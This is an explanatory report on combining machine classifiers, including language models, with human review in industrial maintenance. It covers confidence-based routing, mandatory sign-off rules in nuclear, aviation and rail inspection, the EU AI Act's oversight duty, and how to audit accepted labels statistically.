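| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.7% | 78.0% | 29 of 46 | 8 of 12 |
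| GLM-5.3 | 54.7% | 72.0% | 30 of 58 | 15 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.7% | 84.0% | 56 of 58 | 3 of 12 |

The best combination paired the classifier with Claude Sonnet 5 and diagnosed one more run correctly than the classifier alone. The model accepted nearly every diagnosis the classifier offered, so an operator would have got almost the same result by using the classifier directly.

Changing the prompt reduced one kind of error but increased another. When Kim told the models to weigh both sources and not to defer automatically, they dropped 6 right answers instead of 15, but missed 161 corrections instead of 140. When the prompt also included the model's own first answer, they dropped no right answers but missed 215 corrections, and accuracy fell to 72.2%. Higher reasoning effort, tested on four models, raised the models' accuracy by 5.2 points when they worked alone, but raised the combination's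 accuracy by only 2.2 points, which could be chance.

The prompts may have made the models too sceptical of the classifier. They described its diagnosis as "not itself physical evidence", and Kim acknowledges that this may have led the models to discount it. The prompts also left out the classifier's probability and its past accuracy, which an analyst would want to know before overruling the classifier. Kim did not test a separately trained rule for choosing between the sources, such as one produced by learning to defer.

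Results on three bearing datasets were less clear. On two of them, the combination was clearly worse than the better source in three of 22 comparisons and clearly better in one. The other 18 were inconclusive. On the third dataset, the combination scored lower in all 28 comparisons, but the classifiers made only three and six errors on 72 cases, so there was little to correct.

Kim also tested deliberately wrong advice. The advice overturned 6 of 23 correct answers on a fifth dataset, from a machine that etches semiconductor wafers. On the bearing dataset with 72 cases, it overturned 34% of correct answers, after subtracting changes that also occurred on the repeated call. That rate fell to about 10% when the summary listed the frequencies at which each fault should appear and the signal strength at those frequencies.

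That extra information can also cause many more false alarms. On another bearing dataset, it cut the share of faulty bearings labelled healthy from 48% to 0.6%, but raised the share of healthy bearings labelled faulty from 26% to 88%.

### A plant with mostly normal runs

Only one in six of the simulated runs was normal, far fewer than in most plants. Kim's counts give these error rates for normal and faulty runs:

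| | Normal runs labelled faulty | Faulty runs with the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 56% | 9% |
| Language model alone | 5% | 41% |
| Combination | 10% | 25% |

With these error rates, the combination would be more accurate than the classifier in any plant where more than about 26% of runs are normal. If 99% were normal, the classifier would be right on about 44% of runs and the combination on about 90%. The ranking in the main test therefore depends on that test's unusual mix of cases.

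This is not a strong argument for the combination either, because the combination mislabels a quarter of the faults. An operator of such a plant would also adjust the classifier to raise fewer false alarms before using it. With only 25 normal runs, the classifier's actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 36% to 76%. A team adding a language model should compare the combination with the better of its two parts, using the team's own mix of cases and its own costs for each kind of error.

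### Sending disagreements to a person

A language model could diagnose each case without seeing the classifier's answer. The team could then accept the label when the two agree. When they disagree, at least one must be wrong, so a reviewer would decide. This can catch some of the classifier's confident errors. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) looks for such errors differently, by comparing a model's output with a known physical constant.

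Kim had no human reviewers, but the counts allow a rough estimate of their workload and effect on accuracy. The classifier and the language model disagreed in 394 to 470 of the 1,050 diagnoses, depending on how often they gave different wrong answers. Reviewers who saw only the disagreements would therefore see between 38% and 45% of cases. The classifier was right in 295 of the 394, so reviewers who are right on more than 75% of the cases they see would improve on the classifier alone. Reviewers who are right on 90% would raise joint accuracy to at least 89%.

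A more accurate language model also leaves fewer cases to review. With Claude Opus 5.5, reviewers would see 20–27% of runs, and with GLM-5.3 at least 49%.

A team should check that reviewing the cases where the language model contradicts the classifier works better than reviewing the same number of cases with the classifier's lowest confidence scores. Kim does not report this comparison. If the classifier raises many false alarms, the team should fix that first. In Kim's test, the language model correctly contradicted the classifier on 54% of normal runs, and a person would have to review all of those runs.

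### A reported gain and some narrower roles

*A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (Wu, 2025) describes a system in which a language model reads vibration measurements and charts and overrules the classifier when the two disagree. The paper reports that the system's accuracy on simulated faults was more than 28 points higher than that of baseline models.

Wu's classifier is a naive Bayes model, which treats each measurement as separate evidence. Two of its inputs, kurtosis and crest factor, both rise when a damaged bearing produces sharp impacts, so the model can count the same impacts twice. A language model has more room to improve on a weak classifier like this than on a strong one. Any gain could come entirely from the language model, so a fair test also has to measure the language model's accuracy without the classifier.

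A language model can also shorten each review while leaving the decision to the analyst. Löwenmark and colleagues built agents (language models that can call software tools) to find past recordings, notes and work orders that resemble a new alarm. Analysts they interviewed wanted fewer false alarms, particularly from faulty cables and sensors. The evaluation is preliminary and relied on one experienced analyst. If such a tool cut a bearing review from 40 minutes to 20, the cost of a review would fall from 50 to 30, and the lower threshold for a perfect reviewer would drop from a fault probability of 1% to 0.6%, so the team would review more bearings.

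Another option is to use the language model before any case arrives, to write extra training examples of rare classes. Malyi and colleagues cite work by Ding and others, who did this for offshore maintenance records. A classifier trained with these examples reached a macro F1 of 0.821, compared with 0.704 for the best standard method for handling rare classes.

*RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) uses a language model only to write inspection reports. An image classifier labels defects on steel surfaces, fixed rules decide what happens next, and software replaces any report that contradicts the result. So the language model can't change a label, but it doesn't reduce the number of reviews either. The rules sent every image with a confidence below 0.90 to a person. The classifier was wrong on two of 270 test images, and both went to review, along with 235 that it had labelled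 correctly. A threshold chosen from an accuracy-workload curve would probably have needed far fewer reviews. A second rule requires a margin of at least 0.10 between the two most probable labels, but it has no effect because a label with a probability of 0.90 always has a margin of at least 0.80.

### Coding work orders

Language models that code work orders often generate the list of codes too. In *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, Zhou and Patel (2026) used a language model and an international standard to produce 137 failure and maintenance codes for unlabelled work orders from 11 industrial chillers.

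Reviewers who check one record at a time cannot easily correct mistakes in the list of labels. Malyi and colleagues let the language model generate its own lists of actions and failure modes, and no expert checked them before the model applied them. Two of the failure modes cover blade layers that have separated, so a reviewer could not say which label was right for such a record.

In the check of 800 records, the author approved 94.8% of system codes, 87.3% of maintenance types, 85.6% of actions and 77.5% of failure-mode outcomes. He approved all four fields in 58.8% of records, so a reviewer working through whole records would have to change something in about two out of five.

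Labels that are reasonable individually can still produce a wrong count. The model gave 101 work orders the action "Replace gearbox", which the researchers thought was too many. They read the records and found 48 separate accounts of a replacement, 34 further accounts that may have described the same jobs, and nine descriptions of work that was only planned or suggested. A planner who counted every label would roughly double the estimated replacement rate, and a reviewer who saw one record at a time would not notice the duplicates.

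### Routing by stated confidence

The easiest way to identify the hard cases a language model should pass to a person is to ask the model how confident it is in each label. Malyi and colleagues tried this in their 2025 benchmark, with 11 models and more than 400 wind-turbine records. Measured against GPT-5's labels, OpenAI's o3 had an F1 score of 0.91 on labels it rated High and 0.50 on those it rated Low, so its ratings would be useful for deciding which records to send to a person. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored only 0.64 on labels it rated High.

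Tests outside maintenance also give mixed results. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) used a small model to grade students' work and sent its least confident cases to a larger one. With Claude Haiku as the small model, this method agreed with human graders as well as the larger model did and cost 76% less. The method failed with Gemini Lite, which gave almost every grade the same high confidence.

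In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models had to identify a text by its author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong.

A language model's stated confidence may partly measure whether it would answer a question or decline it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On one set of factual questions, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.52. Its confidence scored 0.94 at separating the questions it would answer from those it would decline.

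Language models also tend to be most overconfident on hard tasks, according to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026). The cases a classifier defers are mostly hard, so a confidence rating that works on ordinary records could fail on them.

Stated confidence is therefore not good enough for routing until a team has tested it on its own deferred cases. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this. The model outputs a confidence score from 0 to 100, and engineers recalibrate these scores on labelled cases. They then choose a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted cases below a set limit.

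To be 95% sure that fewer than 5% of accepted labels are wrong, a team needs to check at least 59 of them against known correct labels and find no errors. It needs more if it tries several thresholds on the same cases. The team should repeat the test when the provider replaces the model, because *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that newer models are not always better calibrated.

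## Cases a person must check whatever the confidence

A person must check some cases even when the label is almost certainly right, because an error could injure somebody or release something dangerous. In several industries, the law already specifies which work a person must check.

### Why a small chance of error can be too large

The cost rule justifies a review when the fault probability is above R/M, where R is the cost of a review and M is the cost of a missed fault. If a review costs 50 and a missed fault costs 5 million, the threshold is 1 in 100,000.

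A team can rarely show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 of a classifier's "healthy" labels are wrong. To be 95% sure of this, the team would have to check about 300,000 of those labels and find no errors. A high confidence score can't replace these checks, because loose sensors and new types of fault can produce wrong labels with high scores.

The rule also requires a price for each error, and a plant may have no acceptable figure for a death. Passengers and neighbours bear part of the risk, and the plant can't accept it on their behalf. Regulators therefore require a qualified person to check certain work regardless of how likely an error is.

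The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a problem's possible consequences to decide who reviews it. It grades findings about steam-generator tubes by how much they raise the yearly frequency of a large early release of radioactive material. If the increase is at least one in ten million per reactor per year, the finding is graded "white" or higher and a senior analyst must review it.

Mandatory review still leaves some risk. A reviewer who misses 10% of faults lets through at least 10% of those the classifier missed, and probably more, because the same faults may be hard for both to detect.

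### A routing table

The table shows one way to combine consequence with confidence. Closing a case means making its label final.

| Worst plausible consequence | High confidence | Low confidence | Unfamiliar reading or suspect sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as a wrong archive entry | System closes it | System closes it and marks the label unconfirmed | Any trained reviewer closes it |
| Moderate, such as lost production | System closes it | Analyst closes it | Analyst closes it after a new measurement |
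| Severe, such as injury or a toxic release | Qualified person closes it | Qualified person closes it after a second, independent check | Qualified person closes it after an inspection of the machine |

The system must base a case's consequence rating on the machine and the faults it could have, never on the classifier's label. Suppose a classifier labels a cracked axle bearing on a train "lubrication problem". If the system looks up the consequence of poor lubrication, the wrong label will lead it to put the case in the moderate row and close it without review.

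Mandatory reviews use time that would otherwise go to doubtful cases. In the earlier example, a perfect reviewer with time for 150 of 1,000 daily cases corrects 40 errors by taking the most doubtful ones. If 50 of the 150 reviews go to cases on critical machines, and those cases are no more doubtful than average, the reviewer corrects about 32. That may be worthwhile if an error in one of the 50 could kill someone, but the lost corrections are a reason to keep the severe row short. To do so, an engineer can check whether each machine has another safeguard, such as an automatic shutdown, that would stop a missed fault from hurting anyone.

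### Nuclear plants: two analyses and someone to resolve them

In a pressurised-water reactor, thousands of thin tubes carry radioactive coolant through the steam generators. During a shutdown, a probe travels through the tubes and induces electric currents, called eddy currents, in their walls. Cracks disturb these currents, but dents, deposits and the plates that support the tubes do too, so a person or a program has to classify each signal.

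In Nuclear Plant Journal (2016), Ratko Vojvodic of the supplier AREVA describes inspections of more than 30,000 tubes, some of them 90 feet long, using a probe that moves at up to 100 inches a second. Guidelines from the Electric Power Research Institute require two analyses of the data. Vojvodic writes that one is typically manual and the other automated, but that plants increasingly automate both.

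In a Nuclear Regulatory Commission exercise with human analysts, each of 11 teams had a primary, a secondary and a resolution analyst, and all three wrote independent reports. The primary and secondary analysts are each responsible for their own reading of the signals, and the resolution analyst is responsible for the final result where they differ. If software does both of the first analyses, a person may see only the signals that at least one program flagged, and so would not see a flaw that both programs missed.

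Vojvodic says a plant must document this independence. The two programs use different detection methods and classification rules, and each must pass a strict performance test. A plant can merge the results by keeping the more conservative one, which accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer cracks.

Two separate analyses can still miss the same defects. Modern Power Systems' *NRC urges review of bobbin coil data* reports that both the primary and the secondary analysis missed several stress-corrosion cracks at the Comanche Peak 1 plant in Texas. The plant found the cracks "fortuitously", in the regulator's word, because it had chosen to do a more thorough examination.

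For the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Application of Automated Analysis Software to Eddy Current Inspection Data*, Argonne National Laboratory ran a widely used analysis program on a mock-up with hundreds of flaws. The program raised a false alarm at a support plate when the voltage threshold was low, and missed real flaws at other plates when the threshold was higher. According to the foreword, using software in place of people may make it harder to detect new kinds of degradation or supports that have moved.

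Machine learning has reopened the question of how much work analysts need to do. Elen's *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* describes a test at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory of two models that read ultrasonic data from welds between different metals. An inspector qualified to Level III, the highest level, checked each of the models' findings against the known condition of the weld. Elen writes that such systems are nearly able to pass the industry's performance demonstration, and that plants may soon have too few certified analysts. Passing would show that a model finds the kinds of flaw in the test, but not that it can find new kinds of degradation. That uncertainty is the best reason to keep a person in one of the two roles.

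#### Work orders

The evidence for nuclear work orders so far consists of estimates. Al Rashdan and colleagues divided the handling of work requests into small steps, estimated the staff time for each and judged which steps AI could take over. They estimated that this could save $14.5 million a year for each reactor, although the savings they list by phase add up to about $14.0 million. They expect AI to save 99% of the cost of planning, 58% of the cost of screening and 40% of the cost of execution.

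Those percentages assume that the methods work. Automated review could save more than any other single function, about $4.0 million a year, but the researchers consider its methods neither fully validated nor ready for use. They rate classification and comparison as more mature. A plant could therefore let a classifier sort incoming requests now and have its staff review work packages.

### Aviation: a named person releases the aircraft

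The EU's rules for maintenance organisations, Part-145, require authorised certifying staff to sign a certificate of release to service before an aircraft flies again after maintenance. They certify that the organisation has properly carried out the work it was asked to do and that they know of no defect or omission that endangers the flight. They don't have to do all the work themselves, so they rely partly on other people's records and signatures.

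Some tasks also need a check by someone else. Part-145 requires a way to catch errors after every critical maintenance task, meaning one where a mistake could directly endanger the flight. The usual method is an independent inspection by a qualified person who did not do the work. In the US, Part 121 of the federal aviation regulations requires each airline to list such tasks as required inspection items. Nobody may inspect their own work on these items, and only the inspector's supervisors, or a manager responsible for both maintenance and inspection, can overrule the inspector.

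When a classifier files finished aircraft records by system code, like the one at GE, its mistakes distort reliability statistics but don't affect the release of aircraft to service. Its cases therefore belong mostly in the minor and moderate rows of the routing table. When an image classifier finds no damage on a turbine blade, its result is evidence for the release. Even if it is more accurate than most inspectors, the rules still require a person to sign, and that person must decide how far to trust the label.

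In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which began to set out what evidence would justify such trust. The proposal covers machine-learning systems that assist people or work with them as a team, but not systems with greater autonomy. The evidence it proposes covers the training data, the learning process, performance within defined operating conditions, and whether users can understand and supervise the output.

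This framework is general, and EASA planned a further proposal to apply it to the separate fields of aviation. The framework alone does not specify how many blades a classifier must judge correctly before a repair shop's inspectors can look at fewer of them. It is also unsettled whether software could ever count as the independent inspector. The existing rules were written for people, and a program trained on one inspector's decisions is hardly independent of that inspector.

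### Railways: exchanging one inspection for another

US railways offer the clearest public test of replacing human checks with automated ones. Federal rules require inspectors to examine most busy track by eye twice a week and to certify a record of each inspection. Automated systems on railcars or locomotives measure track geometry, such as the distance between the rails and their relative height. These systems use thresholds more than learned classes, but as with classifiers, an organisation using them must decide which human checks it can drop.

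The major freight railroads began testing combinations of automated measurement and fewer visual inspections in 2018. According to the Federal Railroad Administration (2025), several of them never went below the required number of visual inspections, so their results could not show what happens when people inspect less often. An advisory group met 11 times without reaching agreement. The regulator exempted BNSF from the rule in 2021 but refused to exempt Norfolk Southern in 2022.

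The Federal Railroad Administration later refused to extend BNSF's programme. A federal appeals court called the agency's reasoning "arbitrary and capricious", according to *Automated track inspection goes national* by the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that favours the technology. In 2024, however, the agency proposed in *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* to make automated geometry inspection compulsory on much of the network.

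#### The request and the decision

In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads, which represents the large freight railroads, asked for a waiver for all its members. The regulator approved a narrower, five-year version on 5 December 2025 and opened it to other railroads too.

| | Railroads' request | Regulator's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
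| Automated inspections | Monthly | At least monthly |
| Time to protect trains from a geometry defect | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Time for a serious geometry defect | 48 hours | Immediately |
| If defects exceed the limits | Return to normal inspections after two months | Return to normal inspections the next week |

A serious defect here is one that forces a speed reduction of at least two track classes. The limits are 2.0 geometry defects and 0.1 serious ones per 100 miles tested.

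The shorter deadlines addressed one of the main objections. The *Letter to FRA on ATI Waiver* (2025) from Senator Gillibrand's office had warned that the request would let passenger trains and hazardous cargo run over known defects for up to three days.

A trained and qualified person must review the automated data. Every reading outside the limits counts as a defect unless that person judges it an error, such as a false spike where one rail crosses another. Someone must then verify each defect on the track and report the measurement.

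The deadlines run from when the reviewer validates the data, so a backlog of unreviewed readings could leave a defect unprotected for longer than 24 hours without breaking the stated limit. The decision requires review "without unreasonable delay" but sets no limit in hours for that review.

#### Defect counts that measure different things

Each side cites large differences in the number of defects found. The Association of American Railroads' *AAR ATI Waiver Request Fact Sheet* (2025) reports one test in which automation identified 200 times more defects than visual inspection. The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology* gives BNSF's figures of 0.01 defects per 100 miles for manual inspection and 4.54 where the railroad combined automation with fewer visual inspections.

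BNSF offered its numbers as evidence about geometry defects, which are hard to judge by eye. We can learn little from them about loose fasteners or blocked drains. In its own fact sheet, the industry accepts that people are better at checking vegetation, turnouts (where tracks divide) and frogs (where rails cross).

Unions argue that automation covers only 26% of the problem, but they describe that figure in different ways. In the Transportation Trades Department's *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025), it is the share of defect types that automation can detect. A publication by the track workers' union, BMWED, quoted in the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026), gives it as the share of all track defects. The two shares can differ widely, because a system that detects a quarter of defect types could find most defects if those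 types are common and very few if they are rare.

The first results under the new waiver look better for the inspectors. BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) reports that people found about 3,573 defects in the first month and automation found 454, a ratio of 7.9 to 1. Inspectors also found defects on track that the automated equipment had already covered.

Part of that ratio comes from how often each method runs. Weekly visual inspection gives people about four chances to find a defect for each monthly automated run. Dividing the ratio by four, as a rough correction, would leave about two human finds for each automated one. The count also gives the same weight to a missing bolt and a dangerous dip in the rail.

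Neither side has published the number of dangerous defects that the dropped weekly inspection would have caught, but that the remaining inspection and the automated run missed or caught too late. That number would settle the argument. The waiver should provide some of the evidence, because railroads must report how far they have cut visual inspections, every derailment, and the cause of any that were due to the track.

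The early reports have gaps. According to the union, BNSF left more than 1,000 miles untested and supplied no derailment data. Union Pacific exceeded the limit for serious defects on three routes and reported three derailments in just over a month. The union does not give the causes of these derailments, so they are not yet evidence against the waiver.

Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect on 2 August 2026. Two trains have since derailed near Altoona, Pennsylvania, on 11 August and 23 October, but the railroad told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region. The derailments are therefore not evidence that fewer inspections are dangerous. Under the regulator's rule, a railroad that keeps all its visual inspections also can't use its results to show that fewer would be safe.

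Human inspection can also miss the cause of a derailment. CityNews' *Overreliance on visual inspections may have contributed to GO train derailment* (2026) covers the investigation of a February derailment at Toronto's Union Station. Screws on nine consecutive ties were loose, missing or degraded, and the rail shifted about 3.5 centimetres. Investigators found that a visual check can't reliably show how firmly a screw holds, and that yearly geometry tests were too infrequent to catch the change. Monthly measurements might have helped, which supports adding automation but not removing inspectors.

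### The EU's human-oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and they must stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

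The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every output. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. A plant could therefore meet the duty by reviewing only selected outputs, if its reviewers can see what the classifier is doing and intervene.

Most maintenance classifiers probably aren't high-risk. There are two main ways for one to qualify:

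- It is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. A safety component is, broadly, one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.
- It is a safety component of a product covered by listed EU safety laws, such as those on lifts or pressure equipment, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment.

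A program that tags old wind-turbine records would be hard to describe as a safety component, but one that decides whether a gas compressor with a suspected crack keeps running probably is one. The Act also exempts systems in the first group that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk, which could cover a tool that only sorts work requests for a planner.

For aircraft and railways, the Act mostly leaves detailed requirements to sector law, which must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. EASA's rules therefore matter more to an aircraft repair shop than Article 14 does.

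These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The law moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the first group and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the second.

### When a signature becomes a formality

Mandatory sign-off can fail because there is too much to sign. Someone who has to approve 1,000 labels in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. If nearly all the labels are right, approving them without looking will rarely cause trouble, but the few serious errors will also be signed off and will appear to have been checked.

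Even without a classifier, people doing safety-critical inspection have to find rare signs of damage in large amounts of data. EPRI Journal (2025) describes analysts who review the equivalent of four miles of ultrasonic data for a single reactor vessel head. Nearly all of it shows nothing wrong, and a sign of damage may appear on only one or two lines.

A heavy workload may also have contributed to the 2021 derailment of an Amtrak train near Joplin, Montana, which killed three people. The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that BNSF's inspector probably missed track defects because of his workload.

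Defenders of human inspection see accidents that follow rushed inspections as a reason to hire more inspectors. The safety board had repeatedly recommended limits on inspectors' workloads, and it criticised the regulator for failing to set them. The union BMWED also argues that inspectors do more than confirm readings, because they consider recent weather, traffic and known trouble spots, and are accountable for their decisions. It warns that if software produces the list of defects, managers will decide which ones can wait.

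This reply is convincing for an inspector who walks the track and can see things the geometry system doesn't measure. It is weaker for someone at a screen who sees only the classifier's label and the data behind it. Accountability may make that person more careful, but it doesn't give them more time or information. It could also be unfair if the organisation blames the signatory for errors that nobody could have found in 29 seconds.

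The rail waiver requires a field measurement for each defect, which is a practical safeguard because it is harder to supply a measurement without looking at the defect than to sign for it. The workload also seems manageable. Jefferies (2026), the railroad association's president, said in Senate testimony that Union Pacific's camera and laser trucks covered 644,000 miles of track in 2025, or 20 times its network, which implies a network of about 32,000 miles. If the railroad tested the whole network monthly, the waiver's limit of 2.0 defects per 100 miles would mean verifying about 640 defects a month, or 21 a day. The same trucks recorded more than 100 billion measurements in the year, and requiring people to sign for each one would be meaningless.

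The safeguard covers only the readings that the system flags. Nobody is sent to measure a stretch of track where the geometry system found nothing, so the remaining visual inspections have to catch what it missed. A plant that requires a signature on confident "healthy" labels has the same problem. It can ask the signatory for something the classifier did not supply, such as a temperature taken by hand, but that takes minutes per machine and is realistic only if the severe row of the routing table is short.

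## Auditing accepted cases, correcting old labels and retraining

Before relying on a classifier, a team can run a pilot to find out how many wrong labels would go unchecked. The classifier labels every new case, but nobody sees its labels, and the analysts work as before. After a few months, the team has separate answers from the classifier and a person on every case, so it can calculate what would have happened under different review rules.

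### Running a pilot

A pilot also needs true labels. The most reliable source is a teardown, in which a technician opens a part and looks for damage, but this works only for parts that have been removed. The outcome of a repair is easier to check. If the vibration returns to normal after a technician replaces a bearing, the bearing was probably faulty, but if the technician replaced two parts at once, this doesn't show which one was faulty. For text records, the team usually needs a panel of two or three engineers, who judge each case separately without seeing either label and then discuss their disagreements.

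Some machines will have a fault that both the analyst and the classifier missed. To find these faults, the team can inspect a random sample of "healthy" machines at the next planned shutdown and follow the others for several months. A breakdown two weeks after a "healthy" label suggests a missed fault, while one a year later probably doesn't.

The team should compare selective review with full manual work, full automation and random review of the same number of cases. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 cases a day, with reviewers who are wrong on 10% of cases.

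| Arrangement | Cases a person labels each day | Errors a day | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full manual work | 1,000 | 100 | 90.00% |
| Full automation | 0 | 58.5 | 94.15% |
| Random review | 150 | 64.7 | 93.53% |
| Selective review | 150 | 33.5 | 96.65% |

A pilot that compared selective review only with manual work would show a gain of 6.65 points, but the classifier alone accounts for 4.15 of them. The other 2.50 points come from choosing the right cases to review, since the random-review row shows that these reviewers make the labels slightly worse when they check cases at random.

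To compare two arrangements, the team needs true labels only for the cases the arrangements label differently. Among the 150 selected cases, reviewers would correct about 36 of the classifier's errors and change 11 correct labels to wrong ones. Engineers would therefore have to determine the true labels of about 50 cases a day instead of 1,000 to compare selective review with full automation. Measuring the accuracy of either arrangement still requires a random sample of all cases.

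During this pilot, people label easy and hard cases together. They may do better or worse once they see only the hard ones, so the team should next let the system route real cases at one site.

*Automated Issue Assignment* (Aktas and Yilmaz, 2021) describes how a classifier took over from clerks at Softtech, a software company owned by a Turkish bank. Softtech receives about 350 reports of software problems a day, and each has to go to one of about 50 development teams. The classifier began assigning them in January 2018. Its daily accuracy was 83.1%, compared with 86.4% for the clerks, which would mean about 3,000 more wrong assignments in a year of 90,000 reports. But the classifier saved about five person-months of work a year, and the time to resolve a report fell by about 20%. Aktas and Yilmaz also found that a gradual transition helped staff trust the system.

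Aktas and Yilmaz conclude that an automatic system can be useful even if it is less accurate than people. That is reasonable for problem reports, because a team that receives one by mistake sends it back. But a bearing with a missed fault stays in the machine, so a maintenance team should agree in advance how many extra missed faults it would accept in exchange for the hours saved.

### Auditing the cases nobody reviewed

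Once the classifier decides cases alone, a person needs to check a random sample of these accepted cases, called an audit sample. If the classifier's error rate on accepted cases is q, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains no errors is (1 − q)^n. For an error rate of 1% and a sample of 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A team that finds no errors in 300 cases can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

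If an audit of n cases finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is approximately 3/n, or 3% for 100 cases and 0.3% for 1,000. For 300 cases, one error raises the limit from 1.0% to 1.6%, and three errors raise it to 2.6%.

A limit of 1% may be good enough for archive records, but it is far too high for missed faults. In the confusion matrix of 1,000 bearings, only one of the 950 labelled healthy was faulty. A random sample of 300 of those 950 would include the faulty bearing less than a third of the time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 "healthy" labels are wrong, a team needs to check about 3,000 of them and find no faults.

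Review time depends on the task. An engineer who spends 43 seconds on each aircraft record could audit 300 in under four hours. At 40 minutes each, 3,000 bearing reviews would take one analyst 2,000 hours, more than a year's work. For rare faults, a team will usually have to rely partly on shutdown inspections and breakdown records, which it collects anyway.

These limits assume that the auditor finds every error. If the auditor misses 30% of rare faults, the same share of tools that people missed in the baggage experiment, the team has to divide the limit by 0.7. It can then conclude from 300 clean cases only that the error rate is below about 1.4%. The cases must also be independent. The team learns little about other pumps from 300 readings of the same ten, so it should draw machines at random and take one reading from each.

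#### Dividing the sample by machine or class

Suppose the classifier accepts 10,000 cases a month, of which 9,000 come from pumps with a standby and 1,000 from critical pumps without one. A simple random sample of 300 would contain about 30 cases from the critical pumps. If the team finds no errors in those 30, it can conclude only that the error rate for critical pumps is below about 10%. If it instead audits 150 cases from each group and finds no errors, the upper limit for the critical pumps falls to about 2%, while the limit for the others rises from about 1.1% to 2%.

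Statisticians call this stratified sampling. To calculate an overall error rate, the team has to weight each group's error rate by its share of all cases. If auditors find 3 errors among the 150 ordinary cases and 15 among the 150 critical ones, the overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. Dividing the 18 errors by 300 would wrongly give 6%.

Dividing the sample by label helps for the same reason. Missed faults are all among the "healthy" labels, so checking many confident "ring fault" labels would not find any. In the audit of 800 wind-turbine records, Malyi and colleagues chose the sample to match the archive's mix of outcomes, which is efficient for estimating an overall figure. But the sample included only 22 records with the maintenance type "Other". The reviewing author approved four, so the approval rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 40%. Sampling more of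 these records would have narrowed that range.

### The mix of checks at Dell

A team can combine the audit with its daily reviews. *Intelligent Case Classification*, a Dell white paper by Wasala, Khatri and colleagues, describes a classifier for technical-support records. Experts validate some of its labels every day. The paper gives the mix as 70% low-confidence cases, 10% high-confidence cases and 20% random ones. These are presumably shares of the cases that experts check, since they add up to 100%, but the paper's wording is imprecise. The reviews are partly meant to find new kinds of problem, and experts can add a label when none fits.

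In the 1,000-case example, the mix of 150 daily reviews would be 105 of the most doubtful cases, 15 high-confidence cases and 30 random ones. If the team drew the 30 from the cases it would otherwise accept, a perfect reviewer would correct about 32 errors a day, compared with 40 if all 150 reviews went to the most doubtful cases. The mix would therefore leave about eight more errors uncorrected each day, but give the team 300 random audit cases every ten working days.

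Only the random cases give a direct estimate of how many errors remain among accepted labels. The high-confidence cases show how often the classifier is wrong when it is confident, but not how often it is wrong when its scores are middling. A maintenance team would do better to calculate how many audit cases it needs than to copy Dell's percentages. If 300 a month is enough, that is about 15 a day, or 10% of the reviews.

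The review screen at Dell Technologies could affect what the audit finds. The list has over 500 labels, so the screen shows the classifier's top 20 suggestions and highlights the top three. The right label is among the 20 about 90% of the time. The shortlist saves searching, but the highlighting could encourage automation bias, which would make the audit underestimate the error rate. For the random cases, hiding the suggestions until the expert has chosen a label would be safer. The screen also lets experts set a difficult case aside to discuss with colleagues, which helps the audit separate uncertain verdicts from clear errors.

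### Finding old records with suspect labels

An archive may contain tens of thousands of unchecked labels. Reviewing all of them is rarely practical, so the team needs a way to find those most likely to be wrong.

#### Disagreement with a prediction

A classifier can identify suspect labels if it predicts each record's label without having been trained on it. Engineers divide the archive into parts, for example five, train the classifier on four and use it to predict the labels in the fifth, then repeat until every record has a prediction. Copies of a record should stay in the same part. Otherwise the classifier can memorise a wrong label from one copy and predict the same wrong label for another, which hides the error.

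Confident learning, a common version of this method, sets a threshold for each class. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes this threshold as an average for the class, usually the average probability that the classifier gives the class on records that already have that label. If this average is 0.60 for "ring fault", a record labelled "lubrication problem" with a ring-fault probability of 0.65 is suspect. The method misses a wrong label if the classifier gives the true class too low a probability, and it can propose a wrong correction if another class passes its own threshold.

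Many suspect labels turn out to be right. *Wake Vision* (2024), which presents an image dataset for very small devices, reports that only 12–16% of the labels flagged by confident learning were wrong when checked. It concludes that cleaning the labels required people.

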